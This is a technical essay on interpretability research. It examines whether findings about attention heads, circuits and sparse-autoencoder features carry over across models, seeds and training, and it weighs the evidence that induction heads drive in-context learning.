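The heads in a layer all read the same residual stream, and the layer adds up their outputs, so their order makes no difference. If someone swapped all the weights of heads 9.0 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the model's predictions would not change, but the name mover at 9.9 would now be at 9.0. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favour any position in the layer. Two runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, can therefore put the same function in different positions.

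Layer numbers are somewhat informative, because layers run in sequence and a head can use only what earlier layers have written. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines what carries over from one model to another. In a blog post about the paper, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a study reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. Nobody should expect the same two head numbers after retraining, so any general finding must be stated in other terms.

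### Ways to match components

Neuroscientists have a similar problem matching cells across brains, since no two brains are alike. They compare cells by gene expression, connections or firing patterns. Trott proposes comparable criteria for matching heads across models, including function, position, time of development, connections and weights. Using any of these criteria requires making assumptions.

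| Basis for matching | Example of a match | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Both heads attend to the preceding token | Heads that read from the same place do the same with what they read |
| Causal effect | Removing either head harms the same predictions | Both models compensate for damage in similar ways |
| Weights, up to a transformation | A change of coordinates turns one head's weights into the other's | Such a change exists, and is not so flexible that any two heads would fit |
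| Place in training | Both heads appear after a similar amount of text | Few other kinds of head appear at the same time |
| Connections | Both heads feed a name mover | Someone has already matched the name movers |

Matching by weights needs a transformation because two models may store the same information in different directions. Leaving aside normalisation and position, a head's attention score for two tokens with residual vectors x and y is xᵀAy, where the matrix A combines the head's query and key weights. If a second model stores everything in rotated form, so that x becomes Rx and y becomes Ry, a head with the matrix RARᵀ gives the same scores, since (Rx)ᵀ(RARᵀ)(Ry) = xᵀAy. The two heads would look unrelated if their matrices were compared entry by entry, so researchers would have to estimate R first. Models of different sizes have residual vectors of different lengths (512 numbers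 in Pythia-70M, 768 in Pythia-160M), so no rotation can align them exactly.

Whether heads in two models count as the same can depend on whether they are matched by their operation or by their effect on the answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found copy-suppression heads in Pythia models doing the Mary task. In GPT-2 small, heads that perform the same operation lower the score of the right name. In Pythia they help, because both names already have high scores when the heads act, and the heads suppress the more frequent one, "John".

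Trott compared when and where previous-token heads form in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten English stories and recorded the highest average share of attention that any head gave to the preceding token. This share tended to rise sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Its curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

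Timing is a weaker criterion than the correlations suggest, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also cites evidence that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens, so a shared time of appearance does little to distinguish them. Trott acknowledges that the study measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

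### Three claims of different scope

A result in another model may bear on three claims about a function F:

- This head in this model does F.
- Models of this kind contain some head that does F.
- Models of this kind compute F by the same algorithm, though with different parts.

| Claim | A search elsewhere finds a matching head | The search finds none |
|---|---|---|
| This head does F | Slight support | Hardly any evidence against |
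| Models of this kind contain such a head | Strong support | Evidence against, if the search would have found one |
| Same algorithm, different parts | Support if the other steps match too | Weak evidence against, since several heads or an MLP may do this step |

A claim about a particular head concerns one set of weights. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small would still copy names even if no other model had name movers. A second model provides only indirect evidence about the claim, by showing whether such heads are common enough to make this one plausible.

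The connection can be weak, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the probability that name movers are common is 0.6 if head 9.9 copies names and 0.4 if it doesn't. A search of a second model has an 80% chance of finding a name mover if they are common and a 10% chance if they aren't. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 8 for the claim that name movers are common, but only 0.52/0.38, or about 1.4, for the claim about head 9.9. If the search finds none, the ratios are 0.22 and 0.77, respectively. Someone who initially gave the claim about head 9.9 a probability of 0.5 would raise it to 0.58 after a success or lower it to 0.44 after a failure.

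A result in another model can weaken the original claim more if it exposes a fault in the method. If the copying test also passed heads in the second model that other experiments had shown not to copy, its false-positive rate would be higher than anyone had assumed, and its result for head 9.9 would be weaker evidence that the head copies.

### Circuits over training and scale

Even within one model, a claim about a head can be true at one checkpoint and false at another, because a head may change its function during training. Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved checkpoint, they searched automatically for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being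 one at 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on.

The algorithm changed much less. Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M does the Mary task. It uses S-inhibition heads to steer name movers, much as GPT-2 small does. At other checkpoints, they selected the heads that passed a test for each role and whose removal hurt performance. They then compared the effect of ablating these heads with the effect of ablating everything that could act at the same step. The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect at their step, and the heads at other steps generally for more than 50%. These shares stayed fairly steady while individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in larger models. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M used no duplicate token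 heads.

This supports the claim of a shared algorithm within the Pythia family, and finding name movers outside GPT-2 supports the claim that models of this kind contain them. But with a share just above 50%, another route could contribute nearly as much. The search also started from roles already described in GPT-2, so it was better suited to confirming them than to discovering a different algorithm. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions, and that they tested only one family.

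### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two papers from 2026 question whether even a single model has only one circuit for a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for sets of connections, or edges, that can do a task when every other edge carries zero. After finding one circuit for the Mary task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, yet both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

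They suggest that this happens because each edge contributes only a little to the output. A large model has so many possible sets of edges that very different sets will add up to nearly the same total, and small differences don't change which name scores highest.

In 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets this sparse would almost certainly share no edges. The 11 edges alone were also enough to perform the task with over 90% accuracy, so the searches seem to have found something important in common.

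Three of these edges, leading from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, reached 86.7%. Head 10.7 suppresses words the model is about to repeat. With its other inputs gone, its attention can't depend on the text, so it probably suppresses each name roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" gets the higher score. In the intact model the head has the opposite effect, so a circuit may do a task in isolation by a method that the whole model doesn't use. However, this explanation doesn't account for why cutting any two of the three edges in the full model lowered accuracy from 100% to about 31%.

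When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges, their search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. It did find circuits for prompts that all gave the names in the same order, which they cite as evidence that the core is not essential. But in those prompts the right name is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed by using position alone.

Their other tests show that the search itself affects the result. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, removes unimportant edges one at a time and visits heads in numerical order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled this arbitrary order within each layer, the circuits had 353 edges on average but only 174 in common. A lenient standard of success also lets more circuits qualify. With another method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their combined edges when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and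 34% when they had to match the model's full output.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can use the same mechanism. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and must predict D. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three samples of each in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands shared 76% of their combined edges in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Circuits from two searches within the same band shared only slightly more, at 79% and 38%.

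They then checked whether the edges found in only one band were specialised for it. They added these edges to the ones found in all conditions and measured how much performance improved in each condition. On average, the added edges improved performance in the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.

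The method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the models used different components for each rule, and found that the method distinguished the two mechanisms. It could still miss specialisation that affects accuracy by less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, or that occurs at particular token positions.

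The two papers share an author but interpret differences between circuits in opposite ways. The second has the better test because it checks whether parts found under one condition also work under another. Chen and colleagues compared edges and accuracy, so their circuits could also be different samples from one larger mechanism. This is compatible with what Joshi and colleagues conclude about circuit searches in general, which is that ablating a circuit shows an effect but is "not yet a unique localisation".

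The overlap between repeated searches in one model provides a baseline for comparing models. If two searches in Pythia-1.4B share 38% of their edges, a similar overlap between two models, after matching their components, would not be evidence that the models work differently. Without this baseline, variation in the search could be mistaken for a failure to replicate.

### Features from retrained autoencoders

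SAE features raise the same problem within one model, since retraining the SAE can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs that differed only in random seed shared just 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few fell in between. Matched features can be about 45 degrees apart at this threshold,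 so "the same feature" is a loose description, and a stricter threshold would lower the 75%.

Masking the features that almost never reappeared did far less harm to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions than masking a quarter as many stable features. The automatic descriptions of the features that almost never reappeared were also more often about spelling and punctuation, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

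These features changed individually, but together they covered a similar region of activation space each time. Suppose one SAE has three features at right angles, and another has a feature pointing equally along all three. Its cosine with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as missing from the first SAE, even though those three features can represent it exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable features in other SAEs. Hu and colleagues compare this with how the heads of the Mary circuit in Pythia change.

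Failure to recover a feature in another SAE counts against the claim that the model itself uses the feature as a unit, though the original feature may still have responded to its labelled concept. Researchers can test this claim by training a few more SAEs and reporting the feature's reappearance rate with its label, or they can make the claim about the subspace instead.

### How independent two models are

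Two models can share a parent, an architecture or training text, and each of these makes some errors likely to recur in both. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so the same head number usually refers to the corresponding head in both models. This makes heads easy to match, but an accident of the parent's training can also carry over. Finding the same function in both models shows that it survived fine-tuning, but adds little evidence about models in general.

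Separately trained models in one family don't start from each other's weights, but they may be trained on the same data. *Pythia* presents 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on public text in exactly the same order. If name movers emerge at similar times in several of them, the shared text may be part of the reason, as Tigges and colleagues suggest. Models from another family may differ in their training text, tokeniser and details of architecture, but most language models are transformers, and many train on overlapping collections of web pages.

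Retraining a model with new seeds tests whether a finding was an accident of one run, but it can't test explanations that involve the architecture, the data or the training method, because these stay the same. If dropout causes backup name movers, as Wang and colleagues suspected, ten models trained with dropout from different seeds might all have them. Testing this explanation would require a model trained without dropout.

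How much seeds add therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only about what a particular architecture learns from particular data, nine seeds can count as nine independent cases. For a claim about language models in general, suppose that results correlate at 0.6 between seeds of the same model and at 0.3 between models from different families. The formula for the effective number of studies then gives 9/5.8, or 1.55 independent models, for nine seeds and 2/1.3, or 1.54, for one model from each of two families. With these invented figures, one model from a second family adds about as much as eight more seeds. The successor heads that Gould and colleagues found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 are thus better evidence of a general pattern than the same number of models from one family would be.

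A failure to find a function in another model is easier to interpret when the two models differ only in their random seed. The cause must then be the randomness of training, unless the search missed the function. If the function is absent from a different model family, the cause could be any of the architecture, data, tokeniser or matching criterion. Researchers often can't compare seeds because, as Trott points out, most developers don't release models trained with several seeds, though Pythia is an exception. The available models also reflect particular research and commercial interests, so even a function found in all of them might be less common among the models that developers could have trained.

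## A worked assessment: induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "kite" followed "red" once, they make the model more likely to predict "kite" after the next "red". Researchers have linked them to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Published studies contain three claims about these heads, and the evidence for one is much better than for the other two.

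### How an induction head works

Take the tokens "red kite over red", at positions 1 to 4. Two heads in different layers work together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records which token it found there. Position 2 now holds "kite" along with the information that "red" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the "red" at position 4, with these records. The record at position 2 matches, so the head attends to position 2.
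3. The head reads "kite" there and raises the logit of "kite" as the next token.

The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). They report signs that GPT-2 can also do this in another way, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the first "red" and the induction head attends to the position after it.

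The three claims are:

- **Operation.** Heads that score highly on repeated random text perform this match-and-copy operation.
- **Share.** These heads cause most of a large model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.
- **Reverse inference.** If these heads are active in a new task, the model is solving that task by match-and-copy.

### Evidence for the operation

The earliest evidence came from the weights of a two-layer model with attention layers but no MLPs, which much of the same team analysed in 2021. The second-layer heads compared the current token with what a first-layer head had recorded, and raised the probability of the token they attended to. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer model with one head per layer that learned the same two steps when trained on invented pairs of items and labels. This adds only a little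 evidence, because a model that small has few other ways to do the task.

In larger models, researchers usually rely on a score calculated from attention alone. They show the model N random tokens twice and compute

I = [a(N+1, 2) + a(N+2, 3) + … + a(2N−1, N)] / (N − 1),

where a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. For the sequence A B C A B C, this averages the attention from the second A to the first B and from the second B to the first C. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores from 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance.

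The score measures only the prefix-matching half of the definition. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) both leave out copying because so many heads copy that copying hardly distinguishes induction heads. But Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that match prefixes and then lower the logit of the token they attend to. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 for prefix matching and 0.20 for copying.

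Most later studies also choose their heads with some version of this score. Crosbie and Shutova repeat 50 random tokens four times. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) repeat 50 tokens twice. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats 1,000 tokens twice. The last three papers cite the TransformerLens library for their method, and Neel Nanda co-wrote both that library and the 2022 paper. If the score picks out the wrong heads, it will do so in all of these studies, so their attention scores count as one group.

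Interventions test the operation more directly. In one experiment, Crosbie and Shutova kept the top-scoring heads of Llama-3-8B but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. On a letter-pattern task with ten examples, blocking this attention in 1% of the model's heads reduced accuracy by 26.0 percentage points, compared with 31.6 for removing the same heads entirely. Most of the heads' contribution to the task therefore depended on this attention pattern. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the heads did, perhaps because heads forced to attend elsewhere output misleading information.

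*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) provides a test that a false claim would probably fail. It gives models with 1.7 billion parameters a special component for copying. If induction heads normally do the copying, these models should develop fewer of them. The models had 4 induction heads on 128-token sequences, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better.

The 2024 inspection of GPT-2 small's 144 heads adds evidence from SAE features. All ten main features of head 6.9 concerned induction, and the annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier work had studied. The inspection also found that head 5.1 usually copies only after two or more tokens match, while head 5.5 copies after one. "Matches the current token" is therefore too simple a description for some induction heads.

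The table gives a rough range of likelihood ratios for each group.

| Group | Studies | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of small models | 2021 analysis, Olsson and colleagues, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | 5–20 | Few other explanations fit the weights, but the models are tiny |
| Attention to repeated random text | Olsson and colleagues, *Reading Without a Reader* and others | 3–10 | Scores far above chance, but mostly without a check on copying |
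| Interventions | Crosbie and Shutova, *Copy-Paste Language Models* | 3–8 | Predicted effects, in heads chosen or counted by the same score |
| SAE features | 2024 inspection | 2–4 | Partly blind, but only ten features per head |

If the groups are independent, their ratios multiply to between 90 and 6,400. But one error might affect all of them. For example, the heads in large models might match as expected while other components do most of the copying. Let f be the probability of an error that would have produced all these results anyway, and R the product of the ratios. If sound tests never miss a true claim, the combined ratio is

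1 / [f + (1 − f)/R].

| Probability of a shared error | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90–6,400 | 98.9–99.98% |
| 0.01 | 48–98 | 98–99% |
| 0.05 | 17–20 | 94–95% |
| 0.1 | 9–10 | 90–91% |

An estimate of about 5% for the chance of a shared error seems reasonable, since only the weight analysis does not use the score, and it covers only small models. The claim then has a probability of about 94% or 95%. The highest and lowest products differ by a factor of about 70, but with a 5% chance of a shared error, they give almost the same probability for the claim.

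### Evidence for the share

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. Few-shot accuracy is how often the model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples. The token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt call it, is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues chose the second measure because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks. They studied 34 models, ran more than 50,000 head ablations, and made six arguments. The last column gives their own rating of each argument as evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

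| Argument | Finding | Rating for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form early in training, just as the token-loss difference rises sharply | Medium, correlational |
| Altered architecture | A change that lets one-layer models form induction heads also lets them learn in context | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Removing induction heads from small attention-only models removes almost all in-context learning | None |
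| Examples | Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model copy text, translate, and match categories | Plausibility |
| Weights | The mechanism found in small models should help prediction | None |
| Extrapolation | Small and large models change in similar ways during training | Analogy |

The sharp rise is from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as earlier. More than 75% of the final difference appears during this short period. But Olsson and colleagues point out that other multi-head circuits could form at the same time and might matter more in large models. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and at most 15 saved checkpoints of each to check the timing.

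Their causal evidence therefore comes only from small models. They rate it as strong for attention-only models and medium for small models with MLPs. Later summaries can easily omit this limit. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, for example, cites them for the finding that ablating these heads "wipes out most in-context learning", without mentioning model size.

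*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) adds an intervention during training. Suppressing the formation of induction heads worsened in-context learning, and promoting it improved in-context learning. The experiment used a token-loss difference, as the 2022 work did, so it provides the same kind of evidence. If the intervention works by changing the training data, it may also have changed other ways the model uses context.

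Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in large models after replacing the outputs of some heads with average outputs. They did this to the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest matching scores, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from doing the same to random heads in the same layers. The table shows two of their tasks in Llama-3-8B, each with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

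| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot alternating letters, such as X H X H | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Sort word pairs by category | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

Removing the top 1% of heads erased 77% of the model's advantage over guessing in the letter task, but only 6% in the word task. Removing the top 3% erased 96% in the letter task and 61% in the word task. Whether induction heads account for "most" of the advantage therefore depends on the task and on how many heads count as induction heads.

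Crosbie and Shutova also tried ordinary language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. On hate-speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones. They caution that the experiments don't test whether other mechanisms also contribute.

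### Function-vector heads

The main rival explanation involves function vectors, which two other groups discovered independently. Suppose a prompt gives ten pairs of opposites and then asks for the opposite of "hot". Researchers average the outputs of certain heads over many such prompts and add up the averages. When they insert the resulting vector into a prompt with no examples, the model often gives opposites. The heads that supply the vector are called function-vector (FV) heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a strong case in the model Gemma 2-2B, where a function vector for continuing patterns of the form ABA raised accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%, while random vectors of the same size gave 0.5%.

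Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in the worked examples and replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts. The head's FV score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer. The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of FV heads did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. Yet in most models, heads that ranked high on one score were also at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

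This correlation makes a simple ablation ambiguous. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than it did for random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. They then removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of FV heads, and removed FV heads while keeping the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing the remaining FV heads still lowered it considerably.

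The other measure, token-loss difference, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, neither had much more effect than random ablation. The small-model result fits poorly with the effect Olsson and colleagues found in their small models with MLPs, but the two studies used different models and chose the heads differently.

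Yin and Steinhardt's comparison may favour FV heads, because they chose these heads by their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads by their attention on random text. Using separate tasks to choose heads and to measure accuracy avoids directly reusing the same data, but it doesn't remove this difference. Sparing the top FV heads may also spare the induction heads that contribute most. Of the 12 models, Llama 2 is the closest relative of Crosbie and Shutova's Llama-3-8B, and its FV scores were very low, so the overlap may not explain the earlier result in Llama-3-8B.

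The tasks differ too. In Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the right label has usually appeared in the examples, so a head can copy it. Yin and Steinhardt describe the target answers in their tasks as absent from the prompt, so copying would help less. Both results could be correct for their own tasks.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of exclusion on three models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that applies its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. But removing many induction heads also hurt it, especially in the second and third models, and induction heads' effect on predicting text grew with the token's position. These results support Yin and Steinhardt's ranking of the two kinds of head, but suggest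 that how much induction heads contribute depends on the architecture.

The two kinds may also be less distinct than their names suggest. Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads start as induction heads and later become FV heads, but none change the other way. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* cites a correlation of 0.82 between FV heads and heads that continue abstract patterns. Removing seven of the abstract-pattern heads lowered the function vector's success from 86% to 65% on ABA patterns, but left it at 89% on ABB patterns. If "induction" includes continuing abstract patterns, induction heads play a larger role, but the claim then covers a broader group of heads than the original definition.

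Even with a fixed definition, ablation can't cleanly separate the contributions of two parts that work together, because removing either one may greatly reduce performance. In *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head reduced in-context copying at least as much as ablating the head did. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that induction heads learn less from context when researchers remove another set of heads, the "context matching" heads.

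### How likely it is that induction heads do most of the work

For few-shot accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters, the studies form three groups.

| Group | Studies | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-loss evidence | Olsson and colleagues, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | 1.2–2 | A different measure, with most causal evidence from small models |
| Ablation by matching score | Crosbie and Shutova | 1.5–3 | Large effects, but overlap with FV heads could cause them |
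| Ablation with exclusion | Yin and Steinhardt, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* | 0.1–0.3 | The result would be surprising if the claim were true, but the design may favour FV heads |

The products range from 0.18 to 1.8, so starting from even odds, the claim's probability ends up between 15% and 64%. Unlike the first claim's probability, this one depends heavily on how the studies relate to one another.

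| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent groups | 0.18–1.8 | 15–64% |
| FV heads fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's result | 0.12–0.6 | 11–38% |
| The two exclusion studies are independent, and the 2026 one adds a ratio of 0.3–0.6 | 0.05–1.1 | 5–52% |
| There is a 25% chance that the exclusion method would favour FV heads anyway | 0.66–3.0 | 40–75% |

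The last row assumes that a sound exclusion test would favour FV heads 80% of the time if the claim were false. The claim is not well supported under any of these assumptions, and under most of them it is more likely false than true.

Counting the papers equally would give a very different answer. Olsson and colleagues, Crosbie and Shutova, *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, *Reading Without a Reader* and *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* all link induction heads to in-context learning, while the two exclusion studies attribute the larger role to FV heads. If every paper had a ratio of 4 in favor of its side, five against two would give 4³, or 64, and a probability of 98%. But the five don't deserve equal weight, because one only repeats an earlier finding, two measure token loss, and *Reading Without a Reader* claims only that the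 heads contribute.

The claim is much better supported for small attention-only models and the token-loss difference. Ablations, weight analysis and architecture changes all support it, but they come from one team and one set of models, so they count as a single group of evidence. A ratio of 10 to 30 for that group would give a probability of 91% to 97%.

### Inferring match-and-copy from activity

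The third claim is false as a general rule. The Mary circuit in GPT-2 small includes induction heads, but match-and-copy would give the wrong answer, "the", because the final token is "to" and "the" follows the earlier "to" in "went to the store". The induction heads instead send their output to the heads that steer attention away from "John".

Olsson and colleagues found other counterexamples in their 13-billion-parameter model. One induction head follows a sentence across its English, French and German versions, where the next word is not a copy of any earlier one. Another attends to earlier lines of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, and puts about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. They describe both as a looser form of the same operation, in which the head matches and completes things that are similar instead of identical. Broadening the operation in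 this way would preserve the inference but weaken it, because the heads' activity would then show little more than that the model is using a similar earlier passage.

Activity can still be evidence in a single case. In the 2024 inspection of random text, heads 5.1 and 5.5 were mostly doing induction when they attended to something other than the start of the text. No one seems to have published the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio, so any figures are provisional. If a head is active in 90% of the tasks that the model solves by match-and-copy and in 20% to 50% of other tasks, the ratio is 1.8 to 4.5, which raises an even prior to between 64% and 82%. A prior of 20%, which may be more realistic for a new task, rises to only 31% to 53%.

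An inactive induction head doesn't rule out copying either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models whose training penalised the usual attention pattern. Some still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring positions.

### The "Triangulated" grade

The Mechanistic Validity website grades published claims about model components. Its *Case Study* on induction heads grades the claim "Triangulated" and calls it the strongest mechanistic claim in the field. The case study is unsigned and reports no second rater. The site's overview, *Case Studies*, lists four grades. Only two results, both about toy models, are "Validated (within scope)", and induction heads are the only entry under "Triangulated". The Mary circuit, successor heads and copy suppression are "Causally suggestive", and SAE features and probing are "Proposed".

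The grade comes from 27 criteria in five groups:

- **Construct validity** (5) asks whether the concept is coherent and testable.
- **Internal validity** (5) asks whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the study controlled for confounds.
- **External validity** (6) asks whether interventions have selective effects that hold up in other settings.
- **Measurement validity** (6) asks whether the instruments are reliable and calibrated.
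- **Interpretive validity** (5) asks whether the explanation fits the evidence and excludes alternatives.

The high grade agrees with the 94% to 95% calculated here for the claim that the heads match and copy. Applying that grade to the claim about their share of in-context learning would be a mistake. The case study describes the claim as being about copying on repeated sequences, but it also lists as a confirmed prediction that the heads drive in-context learning on repeated text. It assesses only the 2022 paper, so it leaves out the work by Crosbie and Shutova and by Yin and Steinhardt.

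The case study also overstates how independent the evidence is. It counts "six independent confirmations", but all six concern one paper's account of the same heads. It credits path patching with showing that the two-head route is sufficient, but path patching is not among the paper's six arguments. It marks the claim as passing because there is no redundancy, then says that larger models have redundant induction heads.

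Its criteria are still useful because they show where to look for problems. The claim passed every internal-validity criterion except control for confounds, which the case study calls "a reporting gap, not an evidence gap". Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion test concerns one such confound, the correlation between induction and FV scores.

### Whether the numbers are only guesses

No one has calibrated these methods, so every range in the calculations is a judgement. An assessor who sets the ranges after seeing the results can adjust them, even unintentionally, to reach a preferred answer. Two assessors could reduce this risk by writing down their ranges for each design before seeing its results.

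But a verbal grade depends on similar judgements, and a reader can't check how much each one matters, as they can with numbers. If every low estimate for the match-and-copy operation were half as large, their product would fall from 90 to 5.6. With a 5% chance of a shared error, the claim's probability would drop from 94% to 82%, which is still likely. The claim about few-shot learning changes from "probably false" to "probably true" depending on how far one trusts the exclusion method. Its range of 15% to 64% is therefore a poor basis for a precise belief, but it shows that uncertainty about the exclusion method is the first to reduce.

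Researchers could replace the most important guess with a measurement by repeating Crosbie and Shutova's ablation in Llama-3-8B on the same tasks, but leaving in place the top FV heads, as identified on other tasks. If accuracy fell as far as before, those FV heads could not explain the original result. If it fell no further than when random heads are ablated, the original result would be weak evidence that induction heads account for most of the model's accuracy on these tasks.
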